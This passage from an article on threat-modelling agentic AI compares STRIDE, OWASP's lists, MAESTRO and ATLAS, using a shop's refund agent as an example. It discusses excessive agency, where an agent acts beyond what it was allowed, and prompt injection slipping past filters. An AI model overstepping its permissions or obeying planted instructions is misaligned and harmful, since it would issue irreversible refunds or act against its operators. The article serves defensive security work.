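Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, thinks excessive agency is ranked too high. He told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's freedom also limits its ability to find and repair its own flaws, and that better feedback would help more than further controls. This is plausible for a coding agent when tests can catch its mistakes and later changes can undo them. It doesn't fit the shop well, because the shop can't recall a refund once the money has gone. The refund tool's limits also don't stop anyone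 from improving the agent.

### Do the guides find more threats?

In the best comparison described so far, by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the STRIDE-based method missed prompt injection, which the two other methods found. All three missed excessive agency, now third on OWASP's list. These results support adding a list of AI threats to a STRIDE pass. But the study compared whole methods on a single system, so it doesn't show how much the list would help an ordinary team.

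The scanner rules built from OpenClaw's past vulnerabilities found far more flaws than the standard rules. This also suggests that a list drawn from a project's own history may help more than a general one, at least for flaws in code.

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) used MAESTRO's seven layers to look for weaknesses in a prototype network-monitoring agent they had built themselves. This shows the method in use, but people who built a system know where to look in it, so the work is weak evidence of how well a team without that knowledge would do.

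In a better test, two groups of analysts would examine the same unfamiliar agent with known flaws, one group using STRIDE alone and the other using STRIDE with a guide. Researchers would count the real flaws and false alarms each group reported and the hours it spent. The hours matter because a team may skip the exercise next time if using a guide doubles the work and helps them find only one more threat.

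### Too many lists

One complaint about these guides is that they overlap and new ones keep appearing. Resilient Cyber's writer, who covers security in the newsletter, expects MAESTRO to be seen as "yet another framework" but defends it by arguing that older frameworks leave gaps. He calls Huang a friend, so he isn't a neutral judge.

Threat-modelling guides can give the same weakness different names. An attack on the shop's budget is denial of service in STRIDE, resource overload in OWASP's catalogue of agentic threats, cost harvesting in ATLAS and unbounded consumption in the LLM list. A team that worked through all four could record one weakness as four separate problems. This year OWASP has also published a maturity framework for agents, an Agent Control Standard and a crosswalk between its lists and those of other organisations. According to OWASP's *Resources Library*, the crosswalk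 covers 51 vulnerabilities from four lists.

The identifiers also change between editions. LLM10 meant unbounded consumption in 2025 and means improper output handling in 2026. If an auditor's report says the shop has dealt with LLM10, the reader needs the year to know whether that refers to a spending cap or a sanitiser.

A shortage of threat lists doesn't stop most teams from modelling threats either. Leath and Huang (2026) write in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that companies already run agents in production without threat models, and that lack of knowledge isn't the reason. This is notable because one of the two writers created MAESTRO.

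Threat-modelling guides give people common names for risks. If the shop buys its chat from another company, the contract can require protection against specific OWASP risks, and both sides can look up what that involves. A security team can compare its incidents with those of other teams. An auditor can check one control against several standards at once, using the appendix to the 2026 edition. Invicti reports that the appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks and records which version of each it used, so the references remain clear if a framework is revised.

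An entry can also give advice that a name alone can't. For example, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends checking permissions in the systems that an agent calls, as the refund tool does, instead of letting the model decide whether an action is allowed.

Shared names for threats help only if somebody checks the control behind each one. A company can tick "prompt injection" on a checklist because it bought a filter, and an auditor who looks only at the checklist will accept that. The auditor should ask what a planted instruction could still do if it got past the filter.

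The shop has a small team and doesn't need every guide. After applying STRIDE to its redrawn diagram, it could spend an hour on each of OWASP's two Top 10 lists, writing down for each risk the control that deals with it or the reason it doesn't apply. MAESTRO becomes worthwhile if the shop starts running several cooperating agents, ATLAS if it hires someone to watch for attacks, and NIST's taxonomy if it starts training its own models.
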